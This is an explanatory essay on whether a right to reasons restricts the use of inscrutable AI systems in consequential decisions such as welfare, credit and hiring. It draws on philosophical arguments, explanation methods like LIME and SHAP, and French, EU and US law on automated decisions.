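# Does a right to reasons limit the use of AI systems that people cannot understand?

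## What a right to reasons is, and what makes an AI system inscrutable

A right to reasons entitles people affected by a decision to learn why it was made, in a form they can understand and use. Long-standing versions require British employers to give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks, and American lenders to give the main reasons for turning down a loan. The subject has drawn more attention since courts, companies and welfare agencies began using machine learning, which is software that learns from past examples how to sort cases. Often nobody, including the engineers, can trace how such software reached a particular output. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

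A woman with a spinal injury applies to a government agency for a disability benefit and is refused. A clerk might have read her file and made a judgement. Or the agency might have used a published points score, with ten questions on matters such as whether she can walk fifty metres or dress without help, and given the benefit to anyone who reached 15. She scored 11, and she can check the sum herself. Or an official might have put her whole file, including medical letters, into a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings fixed during training, and got back a figure below the agency's cut-off. In each case she can ask why she was refused, but the agency has very different material for an answer.

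The right covers consequential decisions, which seriously affect a person's liberty, income, health, status or opportunities. Bail and parole decisions count, but a film recommendation does not. The boundary is unclear, partly because small decisions add up. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every application included a personality test, and every employer turned him down. He learned only that he had scored "red", and he heard that from a friend. One shop's rejection matters little, but similar tests at every shop can shut a person out of work. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses his case. Her paper *The Right to Explanation* (2021) also requires that the decision-maker be an institution people cannot realistically avoid, either because it coerces them or because it distributes goods,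 such as credit, that are very hard to do without. A welfare agency easily meets this condition.

### What "reasons" can mean

The clerk could truthfully give several kinds of reasons for the refusal. He could cite the rule he applied, that nobody who can do desk work for sixteen hours a week qualifies. He could cite the facts he relied on, such as a consultant's letter stating that the applicant can do twenty. He could give a causal explanation, an account of what actually produced the refusal, which might include things he would rather leave out, such as a quota of approvals that he had already used up. Or he could offer a justification, an account of why the refusal is right or acceptable, whatever produced it. For example, he could say that the fund is limited and exists for people who cannot earn.

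Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because her husband owns a low-sugar drinks company. The case for the tax would be just as good, but it would not be why she acted.

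Many philosophers add another kind of reason, one that merely explains an action. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so his motivating reason is false. The fact that he believed it explains the killing, but nothing favours it. The clerk could make a similar mistake, refusing the claim because he has mixed up two files and thinks the claimant has a full-time job, when she has no job. If he tells her only the rule that people in full-time work do not qualify, she will be baffled, but if he tells her he refused the claim because she has a full-time job, she will spot the mistake at once.

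Vredenburgh sorts explanations along similar lines. She thinks people usually need the rule and the main reasons for it, so that they can contest a decision, and general knowledge of what tends to cause the outcome, so that they can plan, rather than the decider's private motives. Her best example is an algorithm the Australian government used to find welfare recipients who owed it money. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, so people with seasonal or precarious work got debt notices for fortnights in which they had earned little or nothing. Once public campaigns had explained the method, people could get the mistakes corrected without knowing how the government had handled their own files.

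That works when the flaw lies in a rule simple enough to publish. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, describes a case where a person needs more. A bank truthfully tells a mortgage applicant that she would have got the loan if she had a longer loan history. But the bank might count loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or because it correlates with wealth, and whether the refusal was fair may depend on which reason it had. The applicant wants to know why anybody chose that factor. Taylor argues that a machine-learning system has no such reasons to give, and that asking it for them is like asking a cloud to explain why it rained. The people who installed the system do have reasons, but they often don't disclose them. If they did, the applicant would have a justification of the procedure, though philosophers dispute whether that can replace an explanation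 of her own refusal.

### Where opacity comes from

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen 2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outputs. Opacity therefore comes in degrees and depends on the person, so an engineer may understand a program that is opaque to a claimant.

One source of inscrutability is secrecy. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for rating schoolteachers, and used the ratings in deciding whom to fire. The model was proprietary as well as complex, and teachers could find nobody to explain the dismissals. Another source is lack of expertise. When Indiana piloted automated welfare decisions, people got denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and did not know what the phrase meant. Before the change, they could have called a caseworker, who would have told them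 which paper or signature was missing. Disclosure removes secrecy, and being able to call a knowledgeable person makes up for much of the lack of expertise.

Disclosure and expert advice do not help when a system is too complex for anyone to follow. The agency could publish every setting in its neural network and hire the people who built it to advise the claimant, and they still could not show her how her file led to the refusal. A system is inscrutable in this sense when no human can follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. The points score would not become inscrutable if the agency kept it secret, because a person with access could still follow it.

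By that test the clerk is inscrutable too, since nobody can trace the activity of his brain. Vaassen reports that critics of transparency demands stress this point. A hiring committee's report never goes into neural detail, and an unsuccessful candidate gets a coarse explanation, such as that her references were unconvincing. The critics are right that people do not ask for every step. The claimant wants to know which considerations counted and how they affected the result. Vaassen's account of causation allows for this. Roughly, a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor alone goes with a change in the outcome. One can know this without understanding the mechanism, as anyone knows what a volume knob does without knowing the circuit. So even if nobody understood the inside of a network, somebody could still establish that a more recent medical letter would have reversed the refusal.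 Taylor regards how far anyone can extract such facts from complex systems as an open empirical question. The clerk can give more than these facts, because he can also say why the letter mattered to him.

### Models people can read, and explanations that come afterwards

An agency that wants to avoid the problem can use an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can trace how it reached each output. The simplest kind is a points score, but even that can be hard to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that if hundreds or thousands of factors contribute to a result, no user can be expected to comprehend it, even if she can inspect every weight. Readability also depends on the reader, since a specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities while a layperson does better with a few weighted items.

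The alternative is to keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, an account that a separate method produces after the output. Ribeiro and colleagues built one of the best-known methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Applied to the benefit claim, LIME would make a few thousand altered copies of the claimant's file with some of the entries missing, run them all through the network, and fit a short weighted list of factors to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to her real file. In symbols, it picks from a class *G* of simple models the model *g* that minimises

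*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

where *f* is the network, *L* measures how badly *g* mimics it on the altered copies, *π* gives nearby copies more weight, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity.

SHAP, another widely used method, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It treats the entries in the file as the team and credits each entry with the change in the output from adding it to those already included, averaged over all possible orders of adding them. The credits add up to the difference between the claimant's result and the average result.

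LIME approximates the network around one file, much as a straight line can match a curve near one point and miss it elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues say that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful to it, and they settle for an explanation that holds nearby. Suppose LIME puts the age of the claimant's medical letter at the top of its list. She gets a new letter and applies again. Her file has now changed, and the weights that LIME fitted around the old one may not hold for it.

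Sometimes no short list is faithful even for cases close to the claimant's, because the network's output changes too irregularly among them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the user an estimate of how well the list fits. They also consider LIME fairly robust to the random choice of altered copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation that users should not overlook. If so, the claimant could get somewhat different lists on different days, even though neither her file nor the network had changed.

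Such methods can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. An approximation was good enough to expose that fault, but it is less adequate as an explanation to a claimant of why she was refused, because she has to act on it.

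### Inscrutable and superhuman systems

That classifier also shows that a system can be both hard to understand and bad at its job. Any literate person would do better on messages that lacked the telltale words. A superhuman system judges better than the best humans at its task, and it need not be hard to understand. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook procedure for finding the shortest route through a road map, outperforms any human navigator on a map of a whole country, and a patient student can check each of its steps by hand.

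If the agency's network is inscrutable and also performs worse than the clerk, the agency can say little in its favor except that it is cheap. A system that is both inscrutable and superhuman is the difficult case for a right to reasons. Vaassen imagines one, GOV-1, that every application for a government job must go through. Vaassen stipulates that it is the most reliable selector there is and that applicants cannot find out what it responds to. Vaassen objects that even if GOV-1 were perfectly accurate and fair, applicants would be unable to prepare, and so less able to shape their own lives.

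Most of this literature did not have to consider that, by 2026, a general-purpose language model can read the claimant's file, recommend refusal and write her a courteous page of reasons that cites the correct regulation. The network generates both the recommendation and the page, and nobody has traced how it produced either. The reasons may be sound, and she may be able to use them on appeal, but having them does not mean that anyone understands how the system works. Whether a model's account of itself can be trusted is a further question.

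### Legitimacy, and the grounds for the right

A well-written letter may also make her readier to accept the result. Vaassen cites studies in which people trusted decisions more when they came with a plausible explanation. Such trust bears on perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision-maker has the standing to decide and be obeyed. Actual legitimacy is having that standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive notion to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime's legitimacy consisted in its subjects' faith in it, and contrasts it with the normative notion, on which the power must actually be justified. A claimant may therefore trust an agency that is not justified in using its network, or distrust one that is acting properly. A legitimate decision can also be wrong. On John Rawls's view institutions can be unjust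 and still legitimate, and on a view like his the claimant might have to abide by a mistaken refusal until an appeal overturns it.

Defenders of a right to reasons justify it in several ways. The first is respect, because an official who refuses a claimant without explanation treats her as a case to process and not as someone who can weigh reasons herself. The second is public justification, which Taylor finds in the work of the philosopher Seth Lazar. On this view, the people in whose name an institution uses power should be able to tell whether it is using that power properly. The third is catching errors, since a claimant who knows the reasons for a decision can see whether she has grounds for an appeal. The fourth is self-advocacy, a person's ability to present her interests to those who decide about her and to navigate their rules.

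Vredenburgh has worked out this last ground most fully. She takes a right to be a limit on what decision-makers may do, which must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which covers having a say in the rules, being able to plan around them, and holding officials to account when they misapply them. To keep the burdens tolerable, she asks for high-level descriptions of the rules, with free experts to help people use them, and she lets institutions keep making decisions with complex algorithms while explaining them with simpler ones. But where the stakes are high and the decision allocates harms or entitlements, she holds that the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to understand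 how to conform to the rules.

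## The argument that a right to reasons rules some AI systems out

A more sweeping argument for a ban than Vredenburgh's runs as follows.

1. Anyone who makes a consequential decision about a person owes her reasons for it.
2. Those reasons must be the ones the decision rests on, and she, or someone acting for her, must be able to understand them.
3. An inscrutable system cannot supply such reasons, and neither can the institution that uses it.
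4. Nothing outweighs this duty or replaces it, and nobody can waive it.

Therefore no institution may let an inscrutable system make consequential decisions.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The welfare agency that runs the claimant's file through its neural network then owes her reasons it cannot give, and it has no excuse for not giving them. A better network, even a superhuman one, would still leave the agency in breach. The argument does not rule out the published points score, because anyone can follow it.

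The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Suppose the network marks the claimant down because her medical letter came from a particular hospital. The agency's lawyer does not know this, and defends the refusal on the ground that she can do desk work. She proves that she can't, and a tribunal overturns the refusal. But the network never relied on that ground, so it will probably mark her down again next year, along with everyone else who went to that hospital. Defenders of the argument therefore insist on the real reasons. The words "someone acting for her" also matter, because a claimant with a good welfare adviser can use a much more complicated explanation than she could alone.

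### Power that the public can check

While Vredenburgh derives the duty from what the claimant needs, Seth Lazar derives it from the conditions on which anyone may hold power over others. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. He thinks such power is suspect even when the people who hold it mean well, because it exposes others to wrongful interference, ranks some people above others and takes shared decisions out of collective control. To be acceptable, it has to serve good ends, follow proper procedures and be held by people whom citizens have authorised to use it.

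Citizens must also be able to find out whether officials meet these conditions, which is why officials have a duty to explain. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. One of them orders a resident to pick up litter that she did not drop. A real constable's order would give her some reason to obey, but he cannot show that he is one. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give him authority. On this view, an agency whose methods nobody can check has a similar defect, however good its decisions are.

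Computers make the problem worse by concentrating power. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In the past, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures or courts. Now the head of the company that owns COMPAS could do it by telling the engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another.

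Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the claimant. If the agency was right to refuse her claim, she will often have no valid complaint even if it used a method it had no authority to use, but her fellow citizens will have one. So the agency need not send an explanation to everyone it refuses, but it must be able to explain its decisions on request, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. If publishing the details would let people game the system or help a military enemy, Lazar thinks officials should explain their decisions to elected representatives instead.

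Lazar's argument may allow some inscrutable systems, because he says that technical explanations of how they work are not essential. Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data its makers trained it on, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the file would have flipped the result, and which people are responsible. An agency could tell them most of this about a network that nobody understands. But Lazar also wants citizens to know whether the system responds to things that matter or to things that merely correlate with them, and an approximation like LIME's may not be good enough to show this. The agency in the hospital example could meet most of his other demands and still not know what it was penalising, unless somebody tested for it.

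Lazar's premises therefore seem to support something closer to a ban than he wants. He accepts that relying on models that even AI scientists cannot understand is in tension with a community's self-determination. He compares such a community to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does well. She is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good.

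### Whether human minds are any easier to follow

A related defence of the duty starts from public reason, the idea that laws and institutions must be justifiable to every citizen from some common point of view, despite citizens' deep disagreements about religion and morality. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applied this idea to algorithms. Maclure (2021), in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, uses it to argue that organisations that automate decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify those decisions.

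Much of Maclure's argument answers the objection that human minds are opaque too, and that people's accounts of their own choices are often rationalisations. If opacity rules out a neural network, it seems to rule out a human clerk as well, and then nobody may decide anything. Maclure replies that this compares one brain with one network and ignores the institution around the brain. A clerk works with written files, supervisors, hearings and appeals, so other people test the clerk's reasons. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* (2023) makes the same point about solicitors, whose clients often follow advice without hearing all the reasons for it. Solicitors must still be ready to justify their advice, and their profession can require them to do so.

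The reply defends relying on the clerk, but it may defend relying on the network too, since an agency can also surround a network with files, supervisors and tribunals. Maclure allows for this, saying that interpretable algorithms are only one possible answer and that institutional answers are often more trustworthy. But if a tribunal asks the clerk why the claimant's letter did not persuade him, he can say that the doctor had not examined her, and the tribunal can judge whether that was fair. The network's operators can only change the file and run it again.

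Peters (2023) points out another difference in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. People who give reasons for a decision tend to adjust their later conduct to fit those reasons. A clerk who writes that he refused someone because a consultant wrote that she could work twenty hours will feel some pressure to treat the next such letter the same way. A list from LIME puts no such pressure on the network. This is a strong objection to explanations that a separate program produces, but it is less clear how it applies to a language model that writes out reasons before making a recommendation and can consult them in the next case.

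Observers can also explain a human decision when the person who made it does not. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) points out that people know the social norms that influence human choices. If the clerk keeps silent or lies, a claimant's adviser who knows the approval quota and the office's habits can make a good guess at the reason. Nobody has comparable background knowledge of a neural network.

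The network's operators might still say that they can supply reasons, because tests on altered files show what would have reversed a refusal. Whether that is enough depends on what the claimant wants the reasons for. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) considers the view that a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decider's perspective. Black-box models lack the recognisable concerns and beliefs this requires, so the paper classes the output of explanation methods as something else, such as causal explanation. A claimant who only wants the benefit may be happy with a causal explanation, because if she learns that a newer letter would have changed the result, she can get one.

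In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child-protection program that tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as turning up on time for appointments, giving up alcohol or moving house. Current methods usually find only a few of the changes that would work, so whoever selects which ones to list is choosing what the parents will have to do. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to ask whether the demand made sense. Pamuk accepts that a correct list helps people get what they want, but objects that it also increases the state's power over them, since they have to take the list on authority. So premise 3 looks false if the claimant needs reasons only to get a different result, and much stronger if she needs them to dispute the rule.

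### Denials that anyone owes reasons

Some decisions need very little explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light. It would be unreasonable to demand more than a simple description of what happened. This exception doesn't weaken the argument, because that description is the real reason for the ticket and the driver can understand it.

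In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny the right much more broadly, arguing that people lack it in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right grounded in public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decisions. They argue that each is either superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to get what matters. They add that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in social and natural science, without good grounds.

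The charge of impossibility is the weakest of these. Defenders of the ban agree that the agency cannot explain the network's refusals, since that is premise 3, and they infer that the agency should have used something else. Being unable to explain a decision excuses only those who had no alternative, and the agency could have used the points score.

The objection that other means work better is more serious, because Vredenburgh herself holds that a right must protect people's interests better than the alternatives would. If experienced caseworkers decided a random sample of refusals again every month, they might find more mistakes than claimants would if each got a letter of explanation, since many people never appeal. A defender of the right can reply that the sample helps only the people in it and does not help anyone plan. But the agency could address the first point by using the results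 to correct the system for everyone.

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that explanations matter in some cases, such as those where only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision about an individual. They think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But rarity may be the wrong test. Few convicted people turn out to be innocent, yet courts let the guilty appeal too, because nobody knows beforehand who was wrongly convicted. The cases may not always be scattered either, since one bad rule in the Australian debt scheme produced wrong demands for many people at once.

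Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, public reason, and medical artificial intelligence*, replies that Maclure's demand can be read in two ways. It may mean that decisions must rest on knowledge of how the AI works. Medicine has never met that standard, because doctors have long prescribed lithium and paracetamol without knowing precisely how they work. Or it may mean that somebody must have good reasons for permitting the tool, and regulators can have those without knowing how it works.

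Da Silva relies on the checks that medical products already go through. A tool typically goes through staged trials and ethics review, and then a regulator reviews its safety and effectiveness. Canadian provinces often order a further assessment of quality and cost before they pay for a product, and doctors who use it must follow professional guidelines. Da Silva would add regular outside audits after approval, and stricter tests beforehand for tools that go on learning from new data. He imagines a tool that has passed all these checks, keeps performing well on unfamiliar data and produces better long-term results than the average clinician. If a SHAP analysis gave a bizarre account of what drove the tool's recommendations, he would investigate further but leave the tool on the market.

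This is a good argument about diagnostic tools, and Da Silva limits his firmest conclusion to lower-risk ones. But he agrees that public bodies owe reasons. He disputes premise 2, because he holds that reasons for approving the tool are enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend over time.

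Lazar replies to such arguments that medicine has features that government often lacks. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, and patients usually have reason to trust doctors, who want the same outcome as they do. But if a judge detains a defendant because a program predicted his rearrest, nobody will ever find out what he would have done if released. And the welfare agency saves money whenever it refuses someone. Da Silva is also less convincing when he extends his case to the rationing of care. He thinks inscrutable AI can meet Daniels and Sabin's standard for fair rationing, which calls for public decisions, relevant reasons and opportunities for appeal. But if such a system put a patient at the bottom of a waiting list, she could appeal without knowing what to argue against.

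### Strong and weak conclusions

People draw several conclusions from a right to reasons, including a ban on inscrutable systems. Which of them follows depends on what premise 2 means by the reasons a decision rests on.

| If the agency must give the claimant… | …then it may use |
| --- | --- |
| the considerations that a person weighed in her case | no AI in these decisions |
| the full working of the procedure, in a form she or her adviser can follow | interpretable models only |
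| the grounds of the official who decided | any system, if it only supports the official |
| the grounds for adopting the procedure | any system, if the agency publishes its purpose and test results |

Taylor holds that machine-learning systems have no reasons of their own. If a right to reasons excluded all AI on that ground, it would also exclude simple fixed rules. A pension office that pays everyone from the age of 67 does not weigh individual circumstances, yet few pensioners feel that they lack an explanation. If the legislature's reasons for choosing 67 can count, so can the agency's reasons for choosing the ten questions in its points score.

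If a right to reasons demands the full working of the procedure, the ban in the numbered argument follows. A points score meets this demand, but a LIME list does not. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, quotes as a common premise the claim that the person affected needs "an explanation of how the machine learning model works". She also notes that some scholars would focus less on that person and more on the public. Still, the full working can leave out what the claimant most wants to know. Taylor's mortgage applicant could see how many points she lost for her short loan history without learning why the bank counted it.

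Letting AI play only a supporting role is a workable compromise if the official's reasons could stand without it. Police may follow up an anonymous tip, but the court convicts on the evidence they find. Similarly, the network could flag a file, and the clerk could then read it and find that the medical letter was out of date. But if he refuses everyone whose figure falls below the cut-off and looks for a reason afterwards, the decision rests on the figure, and his refusal letter misstates the reason for it. An agency could check for this by counting how often clerks depart from the network's recommendation.

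The weakest conclusion requires only disclosure. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) propose that institutions explain an algorithm as something people built for a purpose, by stating its goal and giving evidence of how well it achieves that goal. Citizens learn a good deal about the agency this way, but a claimant learns very little about her own case. If the agency reports that one in twenty of its network's refusals is wrong, she still does not know whether hers is.

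Pamuk asks for more than this. She wants governments to justify the system as a whole to the public by standards that citizens have settled politically, so that people can hold someone responsible for how it spreads benefits and burdens. One of her examples is the American "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, under which the State Department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The students saw no evidence against them, and the government did not say how it was using the tool. Disclosing the phrases that the tool looked for would have helped individuals avoid them, but the public still would not have known whether the policy was defensible or whom to blame for it.

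Other philosophers would drop the requirement that the reasons given be the actual reasons for the decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that AI whose decisions people can justify is at least as fair as transparent AI, and better for anyone who wants to challenge a decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, suggest that a person might claim a justification as a right when the decision concerns scarce goods such as medical care. Lazar replies to such proposals that a justification alone shows only that a decision was good, not how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. The claimant whose hospital counted against her has the more practical complaint that the justification gave her the wrong thing to challenge.

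### What would decide the argument

Even Lazar accepts only a weaker form of premise 4, since he allows that other considerations can sometimes override the demand for explanation and treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. He replies to people who put accuracy first that their reasoning would also excuse a wise and benign dictator. The strength of this reply depends partly on how much accuracy an agency loses by using only interpretable models, and on whether legitimacy justifies the extra wrong refusals. Premise 4 would also fail if the claimant could choose the more accurate system and give up her right to reasons.

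People accept the decisions of juries and lotteries without reasons, which counts against premise 1, though laws that already require reasons give it some support. Trust in experts who cannot say how they reached a judgement counts against a strict reading of premise 2, but the idea that law must consist of public words, which people can read and argue over, supports one. Premise 3 would be hardest to deny if an AI system sorted cases by concepts that humans do not have, because even a perfect record of its workings might then be impossible to translate into terms people understand. It would be easier to deny if laypeople could learn to use good explanations of complex systems.

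The danger that people will gradually lose control of their institutions would strengthen premise 1 in a different way, because it gives everyone a stake in whether the claimant gets reasons. It would also make it harder to see how she could waive her right to them on her own.

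## Laws that already bar decisions nobody can explain

Lawmakers and judges in several countries already limit automated decisions because somebody must be able to explain them. French agencies may not rely solely on some kinds of algorithm to make decisions. European data protection law and American credit law limit automated decisions less directly. They require decision-makers to give reasons, so anyone whose system cannot supply them must decide another way. Other rules require a person to decide, even when the computer's method is easy to understand.

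### French agencies and self-revising algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that let public agencies, on certain conditions, decide individual cases by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that can review French statutes before they come into force. They objected that some algorithms change the rules they apply as they learn, so an agency might not know which rules had produced its decision and could not publish them in advance.

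The court upheld the law but limited how agencies could use it. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) requires an agency to keep control of its algorithm, and of any changes in it, so that the agency can explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case. The judges therefore barred agencies from basing a decision solely on algorithms "susceptibles de réviser eux-mêmes les règles qu'ils appliquent" (capable of revising by themselves the rules they apply) "sans le contrôle et la validation du responsable du traitement" (without the control and validation of the body responsible for the processing). Their reasoning is much like the numbered argument.

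The ban on self-revising algorithms is narrow. It does not cover the welfare agency's neural network, which does not revise itself while it is in use. The agency would still have to explain in detail how the network treated the claimant's file, and it seems to be in breach if nobody can do that. But the judges did not say how much detail is enough or what validation involves. An agency that retrained its network every month could have an official approve each version after looking at its error rates, even if he did not understand how any of the versions worked.

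Another difficulty is that the judges defended the law on the ground that agencies would apply rules and criteria they had set in advance. That describes a points score well but a network poorly, because the agency chose the network's training examples and approved the result without anyone writing the rules.

An agency that lets an algorithm decide alone must also meet three conditions. It must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, describe the algorithm's main features. If secrecy prevents that, the algorithm may not decide alone. People must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever hears the appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm. Finally, the algorithm may not process sensitive data, which include data about health. Because the disability claimant's file is full of medical information, a French agency could not let software decide her claim alone,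 even if the software only added up the ten answers in the points score.

French law therefore does not forbid AI in public administration, and officials can use an algorithm as an aid if they really make the decision themselves. But when an algorithm decides alone, the duty to explain in detail comes close to requiring an interpretable model, and a general written summary of how the algorithm works would not be enough. The ruling concerned public agencies, so it does not cover banks or employers.

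### What a company must tell the person it scores

In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, largely settled a years-long disagreement about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet, a company that specialises in them. When she asked how the company had scored her, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

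An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, so she went to court again. The new court appointed an expert, who thought she should get the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data counted the same. He also thought she should get a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company told her.

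In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The court reasoned that the regulation entitles people to contest an automated decision and give their point of view, which they cannot do properly unless they understand why the decision went against them. This is close to Vredenburgh's case for the right, although the court reached it by interpreting a regulation.

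The same purpose explains why the judges held that a company cannot simply hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, since neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The company must instead explain, in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Premise 2 of the argument allows an adviser to understand on her behalf, but under this ruling a company cannot send her an explanation that only an expert could read and expect her to find an expert. The company must meet this duty even if its calculations are complex.

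A system that nobody understands might still meet the requirement. The judges said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The welfare agency could test its network on altered copies of the claimant's file and report the results truthfully without anyone understanding the network. Reasons written afterwards by a language model would be less likely to suffice, because they might describe a procedure that nobody had applied. The judges were discussing credit scoring and left the assessment to the national court, so it remains unsettled how much a company could rely on tests of altered files in a harder case.

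The GDPR does not require companies to use interpretable models. A short written explanation can be enough, as long as it is accurate. But the right to an explanation discourages the use of systems that nobody can explain, because a company that cannot find out why its system made a decision cannot comply.

Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain a decision. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where this would reveal a business secret, but the EU Court of Justice ruled that such a general exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR. The company must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An independent body can therefore check the explanation, though the person may not be able to.

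Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, a class that includes many systems for deciding about benefits, credit and jobs. The person affected can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, and a written summary could be enough to answer them. Unlike the GDPR rules on automated decisions, Article 86 applies even if the computer did not decide alone, so it would cover a case where a clerk read the network's figure and then refused the claim.

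It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had come into force and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so a claimant could argue that the delay does not affect it. An agency could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems and means little until the rules for those systems apply.

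### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain why they refused credit long before anyone used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot merely cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. A lender that told Kyle Behm only that he was "red" would have broken this rule.

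The stated reasons also have to be the real ones. The official commentary (CustomsMobile's copy, checked for updates in August 2026) deals with lenders who use a standard form and tick the closest reason. A lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies must tell a rejected applicant that she had insufficient bank references, not insufficient credit references. Otherwise, an applicant with excellent references from finance companies would go and collect more of them.

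In *Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, stated that the law does not let lenders use complex algorithms when this means that "they cannot provide the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal. Of the official statements discussed here, this one comes closest to the numbered argument. The CFPB objected to lenders choosing a model and then claiming that it makes giving reasons impossible, not to complexity itself.

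The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the withdrawal notice did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents. The bureau's general reason was that it no longer had a policy of issuing guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal was not necessarily final. The circular had only interpreted the Act and Regulation B, so its withdrawal did not repeal either of them. A lender that cannot give specific and accurate reasons still has a legal problem, but the bureau's guidance that it must give up the algorithm is no longer in effect.

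American credit law doesn't forbid AI or explicitly require an interpretable model. A lender can comply by giving a short written list of reasons, but getting that list right is hard with a neural network. If the lender fits a LIME approximation to the network and copies out the top few factors, the list could misstate the real reasons, much as it could if the lender ticked the closest box on a form. A lender using a points score avoids this problem because it can see where the applicant lost points.

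### Rules that require a person to decide

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and all three require safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

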